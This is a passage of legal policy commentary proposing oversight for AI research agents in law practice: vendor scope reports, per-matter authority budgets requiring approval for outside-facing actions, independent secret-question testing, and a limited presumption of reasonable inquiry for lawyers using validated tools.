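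The case for a mandate is strongest for scope reports. They resemble what Raworth asks vendors to provide voluntarily, they take little effort to produce, and lawyers cannot produce them without the vendor's help. Courts have no general power over vendors, but they could require anyone who uses an agent in a case to keep a scope report. Lawyers would then have a reason to buy only tools that produce one.

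Agents that can send messages or file documents need stronger controls. Legal Reader's *Before a Legal AI Agent Files Anything, Require an Action Receipt* proposes an "authority budget" for each matter. A research agent might be allowed to read certain folders and draft an internal summary, but need separate approval for any action with consequences outside the firm.

An independent test body would have to write good questions, keep them secret, publish results for each version of a tool and refuse to let vendors withdraw bad scores. There is a precedent in document review, where computing researchers developed the methods for testing technology-assisted review (TAR) and courts came to accept them. Testing a research agent will be harder, since lawyers often disagree about which cases a good answer should include.

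Lighter duties would give lawyers a reason to choose tested tools and vendors a reason to submit to tests. Opinion 512 already lets a lawyer check less after testing a tool. A court rule could go further and presume that a lawyer made a reasonable inquiry if the lawyer used a validated tool for a task the test covered, read the scope report and sampled what the tool discarded. The presumption would suit searches through large collections, where some misses are unavoidable. It should not cover citations in a brief, because the lawyer can read the cited cases and a single false citation can mislead a judge. It would also have to lapse whenever the vendor changed the model, until someone tested the new version.
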